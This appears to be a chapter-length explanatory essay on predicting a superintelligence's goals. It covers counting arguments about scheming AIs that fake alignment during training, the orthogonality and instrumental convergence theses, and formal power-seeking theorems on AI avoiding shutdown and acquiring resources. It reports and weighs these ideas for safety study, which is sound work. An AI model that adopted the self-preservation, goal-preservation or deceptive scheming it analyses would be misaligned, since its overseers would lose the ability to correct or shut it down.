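| 50 | 50 | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 90 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The last row contains as many possible minds as the first. A detailed copy of a human brain would supply nearly all of the bits, and training on human writing may supply many of them. A process can also settle some of the choices the wrong way, which makes human-like goals even less likely than the simplicity weighting suggests. So the example doesn't favour optimists or pessimists, though odds of 1 in 1,000 should still worry someone who hopes for human-like goals.

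### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have long argued about this in connection with scheming. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting this. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because doing well now helps it get what it wants later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

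Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be lots of ways a system could end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we can explain why training would avoid it. He admits this argument is "not especially principled".

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond by using the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false. They consider a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that gets the 992 examples right could give any answers to the rest. The number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and the share that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would be useless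 on new problems, but networks trained this way get new problems right.

Ordinary training can find networks that work well on new examples even when many bad networks are within reach. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of them were close neighbours of the networks that ordinary training found, which were 98.5% accurate on new examples.

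Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for the six faces of a die only because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would predict that dice often balance on their corners.

Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, replied that a proper count, of the programs that could produce each behaviour, doesn't predict useless networks. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has room for 1,000 bits. If the rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs follow the rule. If memorising the training examples takes 600 bits, only 400 are free, so 2^400 programs memorise them and give arbitrary answers to everything else. The programs that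 follow the rule outnumber those that memorise by 2^500 to one. More programs produce simple behaviour because it leaves more bits free, which is why Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

Byrnes thinks this kind of count still favours schemers. Specifying an AI that has some goal or other takes fewer bits than specifying one that wants to be helpful, because an arbitrary goal can be left blank and filled in at random, while helpfulness has to be specified.

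Zack Davis, another commenter, asked what counting possible goals still adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Davis also cited an experiment in which an AI was supposed to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin to random places in about 2% of the training rounds fixed this. A huge number of strange goals would have fitted those rounds equally well, but the AI learned the intended one.

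Byrnes answered that the AI in the game was far too simple to scheme. A system that understands it is in training can give the right answers whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is much weaker evidence about them. He accepts that counting arguments are negligible evidence if we have other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether results from simple systems apply to systems that understand they are in training.

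Belrose and Pope also object that an AI may not have a separate "goal slot" for chance to fill. They think a trained network has a large collection of habits, which people summarise by talking about its goals. If so, my 100 bits of goals are the wrong thing to count.

But a system could be made up of habits and still work steadily towards one outcome, so this objection doesn't show that the outcome will be good.

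Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify such a low number. They also need evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they only sketch briefly. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

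The discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* got closer to agreement. One commenter argued that friendly minds will be rare under almost any distribution unless somebody puts very specific information into it. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would give them legs, yet evolution produces clever animals with legs quite easily. We don't know how hard it is to find a training process that produces friendly minds as easily.

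The author accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, but thinks they should count for less the further they are from how developers train AI. The commenter, who defends counting arguments, gave the first numbers that came to mind. A random network with superhuman intelligence would have an astronomically small chance of being friendly, but starting from a pretrained model might raise this to 20%, and further training to 50%. Even on this defender's estimates, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the details of training.

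### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't require a probability distribution. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. On a graph with these axes, almost every point is a possible agent.

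The thesis covers "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goals, because there are exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complex goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and that connection may require some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

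Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and writes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple it, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He then defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

The thesis is easiest to see for an AI that gives each outcome a score and picks the action with the highest expected score. If we change the scores, the same planning ability serves a different goal. But neural networks and humans don't have a separate list of scores, as Armstrong points out, so he also argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to accept two claims about some goal. The first is that no efficient AI could pursue it, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources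 trying to build one. The second is that a highly motivated society couldn't achieve it by its own efforts.

It is hard to believe that an intelligent agent could not effectively pursue the goal of counting the sand on Boracay. If somebody offered a large enough reward, clever people could organise the count very well. They would be counting for the reward and not for its own sake, but they would need the same planning skills in either case. A critic who thinks the motive matters has to explain why those skills would stop working in an agent that simply wanted the sand counted.

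### Whether a clever mind would reject a bad goal

The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and, as a result, want to do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, a machine could know that killing people is wrong and have no desire to avoid doing wrong.

The thesis doesn't depend on Hume, however. Bostrom describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves. First, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, as when somebody convinced that eating meat is wrong eats it anyway. Second, an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Third, somebody could build an intelligent system that has nothing like our beliefs and desires but still pursues whatever final goal its makers give it.

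Bostrom also considers the view that some goals are irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about suffering on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack the ability to understand them.

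This defence depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence", and Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the meaning is too narrow for the way people use the thesis. The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they concern different kinds of intelligence. An AI that escaped our control would need general intelligence, which is the whole range of human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal, and a chess program can have a great deal of it while knowing nothing about the world beyond the board.

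People can reflect on their goals and change them. Somebody brought up to count sand, for example, might decide that there are better things to do. Müller and Cannon expect that a general intelligence could reflect on and change its goals too. They also ask why a superintelligent Go player could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. An AI that reflects on its goal has to judge the alternatives by some standard, and its standard is the goal it already has. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually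 keep its present one.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips in return. The paperclip maker agrees to change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström thinks that the Go player could consider the idea that killing everyone has negative utility. But if utility means winning at Go, and killing everyone doesn't change how many games the player wins, then the idea is false. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept false ideas.

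The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. This answer keeps the thought experiment consistent, but we can't learn from it which of the two goals a real AI would have. Häggström also notes that people are often unsure what their final goals are and try out different ones. A trained AI might be like that too, in which case his argument about the paperclip maker wouldn't apply to it in any simple way.

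He leaves open whether moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, is true, but he believes the case for taking AI risk seriously holds even if it is. Moral realism would refute the orthogonality thesis only if every sufficiently good planner also discovered the moral facts, and knowing them overrode whatever else the planner wanted. The participants who expected OmegaAI to become kinder as it became more intelligent were assuming something like this, unless they were relying on its developers to make it kinder.

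The thesis is therefore plausible as a claim about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict what the first superintelligence will want. Armstrong expects a specific team to build it using specific methods, probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. The team might fail to give it those goals, or might succeed and then realise that they had wanted something else. He writes that for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

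### Three ways to predict goals

Yampolskiy argues that some minds have so many more possible states than a human mind that no human could fully understand them. But we don't always have to understand a mind fully to predict what it will try to do. A chess beginner can't follow a grandmaster's plans, but can predict that she will try to win. Bostrom describes three ways to make such predictions about a superintelligence.

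If the designers can give an AI the goal they want and make it keep that goal, we can predict that the AI will pursue it. We can do this before the AI exists, provided we know who will build it and what they want. Greater intelligence doesn't make the prediction less reliable, because it only makes the AI better at pursuing the goal. The difficulty is knowing whether the designers will succeed.

A mind copied from a human brain may keep some of that person's motives even after being enhanced to superintelligence. But the copying, the enhancement, or the mind's ordinary operation could corrupt its goals, so predictions based on the person's motives become less reliable with each alteration.

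Most agents have instrumental reasons to seek things like their own survival, so we can expect them to do so even if we don't know their final goals. Bostrom thinks such predictions are more reliable for more intelligent agents, since those agents are more likely to notice what would be useful to them.

We know a good deal about what the designers of an xAI model intend, because Musk has told us, and the main doubt is whether training will achieve it. We know nothing about who designed a simulator, or whether anybody did. But an ancestor-simulation is one that simulators run of their own past, so if we are living in one, their ancestors were people much like us. The simulators may have inherited some of our motives, depending on how much they have changed since.

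## What can be inferred about an agent whose final goals are unknown

Even without knowing a superintelligence's final goals, we can test a prediction that it will take revenge, put itself first, or want power. We imagine an agent that lacks the predicted motive and has some other final goal, and ask whether it would adopt the motive as a means to that goal. If it would, we can work out why the motive is useful and when it would stop being useful. If it wouldn't, anyone who still expects the motive has to explain how the mind acquired it, for example through evolution or by copying from a human brain.

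Yudkowsky applies this test to several human motives in *Creating Friendly AI*. Retaliation and selfishness each have a part that an agent could derive and a part that only evolution explains.

### Retaliation

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that gets punched on the nose would hit back only if it concluded that doing so was worthwhile. Yudkowsky suggests it might get the idea of an opponent from chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other. Even then it might not hit back, since a machine that strikes a human in front of a crowd could face far worse consequences than those of the punch.

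Yudkowsky argues that an AI would gain little from turning retaliation into an instinct, even if retaliation is useful. People often object that it would do so because instincts are faster. He replies that humans need instincts because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which leaves no time to reason during a fight. A processor that takes two billion steps a second can repeat a familiar piece of reasoning almost instantly. He guesses that an instinct would save the AI at most 1% of its reaction time, and it would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged its own goals. The figures are rough, but the argument holds as long as the time saved matters less than the harm from those mistakes.

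An agent could derive a policy of hitting back when this deters future attacks, but not a grudge that lasts after the attacker has gone for good and nobody else is watching. Yudkowsky allows that a fairly stupid AI might punch back because it had read that people do, but we could predict such imitation only by knowing what the AI had read.

### Selfishness

Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs a certain amount of computer memory to predict congestion. If somebody removes some of the memory, the AI has a reason to object, much as it would if they removed the traffic lights. It protects itself because, like the lights, it is needed to control the traffic.

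Evolution selected individuals, so it gave humans self-centred goals. Yudkowsky argues that a designed mind will not have such goals unless something puts them there. Suppose engineers want to scrap an AI that manages traffic and install a better one. If the AI's only goal is to improve traffic, it should help them, whereas few people would agree to be destroyed so that a better worker could replace them.

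An AI would have reason to cooperate with rough equals whatever its goals, but we can't infer that it would stay loyal to people who can no longer help or hurt it. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that wants only to build a 200-foot cheesecake has a reason to stay on good terms with anyone who can help or hurt it. That reason disappears once the AI is so powerful that nobody can do either. Human friends often stay loyal even when it is against their interests. Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, because our ancestors couldn't tell which friends they would need later, and people preferred allies who wouldn't desert them.

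### The instrumental convergence thesis

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that many different AI systems would arrive at the same few motives. He imagined a superintelligent chess computer, programmed only to play well, that would improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources because doing so would help it win. He called such motives "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He notes that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

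Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, because it can often do something later to advance that goal. This reason is weaker if the goal will soon be achieved, or if something else would pursue it equally well. Bostrom notes that software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI may care very little whether a particular copy survives.

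He considers keeping one's goals more fundamental. The reasoning is the same as for Häggström's paperclip maker, which judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. This applies only to final goals. The agent should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it learns of a better way to reach its final goals.

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception in which an agent might change its final goals. It might do so to make an impression on others. For example, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals can safely make deals with it. (This gives an AI a way to become loyal that Yudkowsky's discussion of friendship leaves out.) It might change its goals because others care what they are, as when a more powerful AI threatens the paperclip maker. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or some part of its goals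 might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that it is better off deleting that part.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent doesn't fail in instrumental rationality by abandoning a goal. An agent that has dropped the goal of making paperclips, for example, no longer has a goal that it is failing to serve. A commenter on the paper replied that we will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, since people are roughly like this and current AIs seem to be a bit like it too. Such an AI would object to a change to its goals before it happened. The reply is plausible, but it depends on how we build AIs, so goal preservation doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone.

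Modest goals don't necessarily lead to modest behaviour. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

### From "could" to "would"

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used Omohundro's paper as one of five case studies. They split his prediction into a weak claim, that an AI with no special design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, because every step in the chess computer's development makes it better at chess and so fits its original programming.

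Some humans are possible counterexamples to the strong claim. Plenty of people turn down powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. If an AI could have any motive a human can have, it could have these people's motives. Anyone who makes the strong claim must therefore believe either that AIs will differ from these people or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this believable but say that Omohundro gives no real evidence for it.

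They also suggest reading Omohundro's account as a simplified model, like supply and demand in economics. Designers could use it by explaining where their own system departs from the model and why. The model would then be useful even if it didn't describe every AI correctly, but it couldn't replace knowledge of the particular system.

### One outcome or three

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to make the strong claim precise. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, in which somebody switches the agent off. The right door lets it choose freely among three other outcomes. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw the utility of each outcome (how much the agent values it) independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties therefore practically never happen.

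Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, with one outcome behind the left door and three behind the right, and can pick any outcome behind the door it opens. If we know nothing about its goals, we can treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. Its favourite is then behind the right door with probability 3/4, so we should expect it to go right with that probability, even though it may have no interest in survival or in having choices.

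Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), prove more general results of this kind without assuming that utilities are independent. They take any set of utilities an agent might have and consider the different ways of assigning them to the outcomes. If the four utilities are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. The 10 lands behind the right door, where there are three outcomes, in 18 of these, and behind the left door, where there is one, in six. The same is true of the largest of any four different numbers. In the full model, an agent moves through a network of states and collects rewards. If one move leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options after another move, and the agent can't reach either set any other way, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the move to the larger set as favour the other move.

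Shutdown usually appears in such models as a single state that leads only to itself, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the reward an agent could expect to obtain from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward the agent gets if it starts in s and acts as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which it subtracts because it already has that. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit, and E takes the average over possible goals. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays for ever in the outcome it picks, the room behind the right door has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three outcomes. The room behind the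 left door has a power of 1/2. (The 3/4 here is an amount of reward, and only happens to equal the earlier probability.)

The move that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first, which they call a detour, is less likely to be optimal.

The result for the two doors also depends on drawing the agents' goals from a distribution that treats all four outcomes alike. Suppose that training makes 90% of agents value being switched off above everything else, and leaves the other 10% with random utilities. Then only three quarters of that 10%, or 7.5% of all agents, will go right, even though there are still three options on the right and one on the left.

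By contrast, making high utilities rare for all four outcomes changes nothing in this example, because each outcome is still equally likely to have the highest utility. The result here depends on whether the process that produces the goals favours particular outcomes.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics of power-seeking theorems but denies that it supports fears of an AI takeover. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's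 welfare.

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that these scruples are among Thorstad's final goals, and that an agent without them would have much less reason to leave the bank alone. This is true, but we then need to know whether an AI will have such scruples, and we can't infer that from instrumental convergence.

Thorstad finds the same gap in an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They divide the universe into regions and show that an agent will strip resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can gain by using them elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this, but objects that if designers make the agent care most about the region where people live, it will move resources into that region instead, and the model gives no reason to expect designers to fail at this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent can care a great deal about our region and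 still want to arrange it in a way we would hate. But as Thorstad points out, that is a claim about how hard human values are to convey, and their theorems don't establish it.

A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours entering it. Either we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would see that all its states are much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

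The two doors show the problem. If we describe the outcome on the left as nine different ways of being switched off, and draw a separate utility for each, nine of the 12 outcomes are now on the left. The probability that the agent goes right falls from 3/4 to 1/4, although only our description has changed.

This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it weakens the informal argument for survival much less. An agent that wants to cure a disease can't do it while switched off or while counting sheep, however many kinds of sheep there are. But the informal argument requires the agent to have a goal about the world outside Dreamland, and completely random goals over states don't guarantee one.

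Thorstad also argues that we can't learn much about what an agent will do by rearranging its utilities. He would help an old lady across the street and wouldn't rob her. Someone with the values he puts on these two outcomes swapped would rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have become that person. Listing more crimes he could commit, such as blackmail and murder, adds many more bad rearrangements but doesn't make him more dangerous.

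Thorstad thinks a superintelligence trained in reasonably good conditions could learn to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. He cites language models as evidence that AI can understand such things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everybody tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it rejected the plan on moral grounds. The reply is good evidence that GPT-4o could identify what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting rather than answering a question. Myers and Everett distinguish moral competence from moral motivation. Thorstad's argument needs both, and the reply mainly shows competence.

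### Having power and pursuing it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also separates what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about drawbacks is a claim about the agent's desires, which we are supposed to know nothing about.

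We can't assume an AI dislikes hard work, but an agent that spends energy to get more energy has less for its goal in the meantime, whatever the goal is. Bostrom argues that with advanced technology, a single self-copying space probe could bring in vastly more resources than it used. If so, an agent that could use those resources and didn't object to getting them that way would have a reason to launch one.

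To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the result for the two doors, because the agent there makes a second choice after going through. If chance instead picked one of the three outcomes on the right, and utilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent would go right only half the time.

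When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. If an action has a certain result, its value to her is the value of that result, which may be very high or very low. If an action could lead to many results, its value is their weighted average, which tends to be middling. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

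Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards actions that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. He suggests that staying alive might even leave more to chance than dying would, if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent.

Gallow's result about one-off decisions is only weak evidence against the claim that an agent would seek survival or resources, since these are useful mainly for what it can do later. His finding about later choices is more relevant, and it partly supports Bostrom. But having more choices isn't the same as having power over people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even reduce Sia's options, because it would leave Sia with fewer agents to interact with.

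The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) argues that the thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. He finds that accounts based on probability and on fit both weaken the case for expecting catastrophe.

### When power-seeking is the default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He describes a situation by the lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power if it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

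Suppose an agent can choose between two situations, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever its goals were, the agent will almost certainly choose that situation. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually get much the same result as dying by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore it.

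In real choices, each option usually rules out something that another would allow. When neither option's range of possible outcomes includes the other's, Tarsney can sometimes compare them by treating the outcomes as interchangeable, as Turner and colleagues do. But he proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

His proof uses agents that are easy or hard to please. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. The table shows each agent's expected utility with each power.

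| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent, which dislikes only one of the four outcomes, wants protection from that outcome, while the agent that likes only one wants a better chance of getting it. Neither pattern favours a particular outcome, since the one disliked or liked could be any of the four. So even if we treat all outcomes alike, we can't tell which power an agent will prefer until we know how many outcomes it would be happy with.

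This problem matters less if an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any agent can use such power, whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, seeking it involves little risk or sacrifice, and the alternatives aren't already very good. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things, the thesis may have little predictive value.

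One agent's power, in his sense, also needn't reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends so polite that whoever names a pizza topping will get it, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give real AIs good goals, and he doesn't argue that their goals will be random. But he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would give us plenty to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone reassured by Gallow's even odds, although neither man's proof shows that the probability for a real system is near 50%.

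### Whether capable agents must have goals

In the formal models, an agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. Some writers on AI treat such results, known as coherence theorems, as a reason to expect any highly capable system to have a consistent set of goals.

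One argument is that inconsistent agents lose out. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with a cherry, a trader can swap it a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana, then the cherry for the apple. The agent ends up with its original cherry and three pence less, and the trader can start again. Yudkowsky has argued that training, or any other process that improves an agent, will remove such weaknesses.

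Armstrong and colleagues doubt that the pressure is so strong. People have inconsistent preferences, and they buy extended warranties, but they don't usually keep losing money to the same trick. An agent that can keep its losses small has little reason to rebuild itself. It may also have a reason not to, since an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out, which might include something the agent cares about. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm if an agent never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet.

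The pressure to be consistent would be greater among competitors looking for weaknesses to exploit. But even a perfectly consistent agent need not have goals in the sense that matters here. Armstrong and colleagues observe that any sequence of decisions can be described as maximising some utility function, if the function is allowed to be complicated enough. A machine that only twitches maximises a function that assigns high value to twitching. It has no use for money or computers, and we would learn nothing about its plans by calling it rational.

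Coherence theorems therefore can't show that a capable AI must have goals about the world. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs, but he is also sceptical of using the theorems this way. He offers a more practical reason to expect such goals. An AI that can carry out long plans by itself can do work that companies now pay people for, so developers have a strong incentive to build one. This is a reason to expect systems that pursue objectives, but not to expect that they will pursue a single simple objective at the expense of everything else.

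### What convergent reasons leave open

We can't infer an agent's final goals from its pursuit of things that nearly every agent would find useful. A machine that calculates digits of pi and one that composes music would both benefit from more computers, so we couldn't tell which we were looking at by seeing it build them. Bostrom points out that an agent may place no value on knowledge for its own sake, but it would still find information useful when it could change a decision. Similarly, an agent might run a simulation to find something out, without enjoying watching it.

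In a particular case, other reasons can outweigh even one that nearly all agents share. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. More resources might be useful to her in general, but stopping to collect them would delay the milk. Bostrom notes that others may already have claimed everything within an agent's reach. The agent may also have to allow for unseen rivals, or for the possibility that it is living in a simulation, and he says we don't yet fully understand how such considerations would affect its choices.

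He also warns that a superintelligence might protect itself or gain resources in ways that would never occur to us. If it wants to calculate pi, we can expect it to seek more computing power when this takes little effort and doesn't conflict with anything it values. To predict whether it will take a particular computer from us, we would also need to know what else it wants, how it thinks we would respond, and whether it could get one more easily elsewhere.

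## When the human model is a good guide to an AI system

Yudkowsky's warnings in 2001 were about an AI designed from scratch. To make today's AI assistants, companies instead train a neural network to predict what comes next in a vast collection of human writing (pre-training), then train it further to answer questions and do tasks for people (post-training). Because the resulting assistant learned from people, and its developers want customers to find it easy to talk to, it starts out near the small human group in the space of possible minds. Bostrom suggested that a mind copied from a brain might inherit the brain's motives, and training on human writing may be a looser kind of inheritance.

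### The case that the warnings went too far

Defenders of the human model also point to its record. Humans are almost the only examples of general intelligence we have. Someone who used them as a model twenty years ago would have expected networks loosely based on the brain to succeed, to need a long period of learning first, and to share some human weaknesses. That forecast would have been more accurate than any based on the assumption that intelligence would come from hand-written rules.

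That forecast was about how machines would learn, though, and a long education doesn't give anyone a desire for revenge. Sceptics add that humans are only one example of a mind, and that we already rely on this example more than we notice. They also point to image-recognition networks that mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. This difference is disputed, because people shown some of these altered images can guess the network's label better than chance.

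The main disagreement is about where human motives come from. On one view, people are general-purpose learners with a few simple drives, such as curiosity and empathy, and their other motives develop from these as they learn. A machine with the same drives might then end up wanting much the same things. On the other view, evolution gave us many specific social instincts. A man set on revenge may wreck his own life to get it, which is hard to explain if revenge is just a strategy he learned. If the second view is right, a machine could learn everything about revenge and never want it. On either view, a machine would not automatically have empathy.

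Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical case for the human model in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*. We know other people can be competent, determined, deceptive and hard to predict, and safety researchers worry about the same properties in AI. So somebody who pictures a future AI as a kind of person may be more wary of it than somebody who pictures it as a tool.

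Herd holds this view only weakly, and he warns that AI systems lack the inborn mechanisms he thinks keep people considerate. He thinks these mechanisms are also weak or absent in the 5–10% of people he describes as sociopathic or psychopathic. On his account, we should therefore imagine an AI system as a person without the kindness. Myers and Everett's participants did the opposite when they expected a cleverer machine to have better motives. One commenter doubted that the public would draw Herd's lesson, since some people have already fallen in love with their chatbots.

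### What Kasparov thought was missing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that mechanomorphism, the opposite error to anthropomorphism, comes from the same mistake, though it can look like the cure. When Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, he cited intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could see a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview in his interviewer's place. Yudkowsky and Soares think he pictured a chess computer as a human player without the intuitive parts of chess thinking, which would play the logical moves and miss the inspired ones.

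Deep Blue did lack the part he had in mind, but the moves people call inspired tend to be winning moves, so its search found them anyway. After the 1996 match, Kasparov wrote that the computer played aimlessly when he gave it nothing concrete to calculate towards, and that he thought he could stay ahead for a few more years. Deep Blue beat him in a match little more than a year later.

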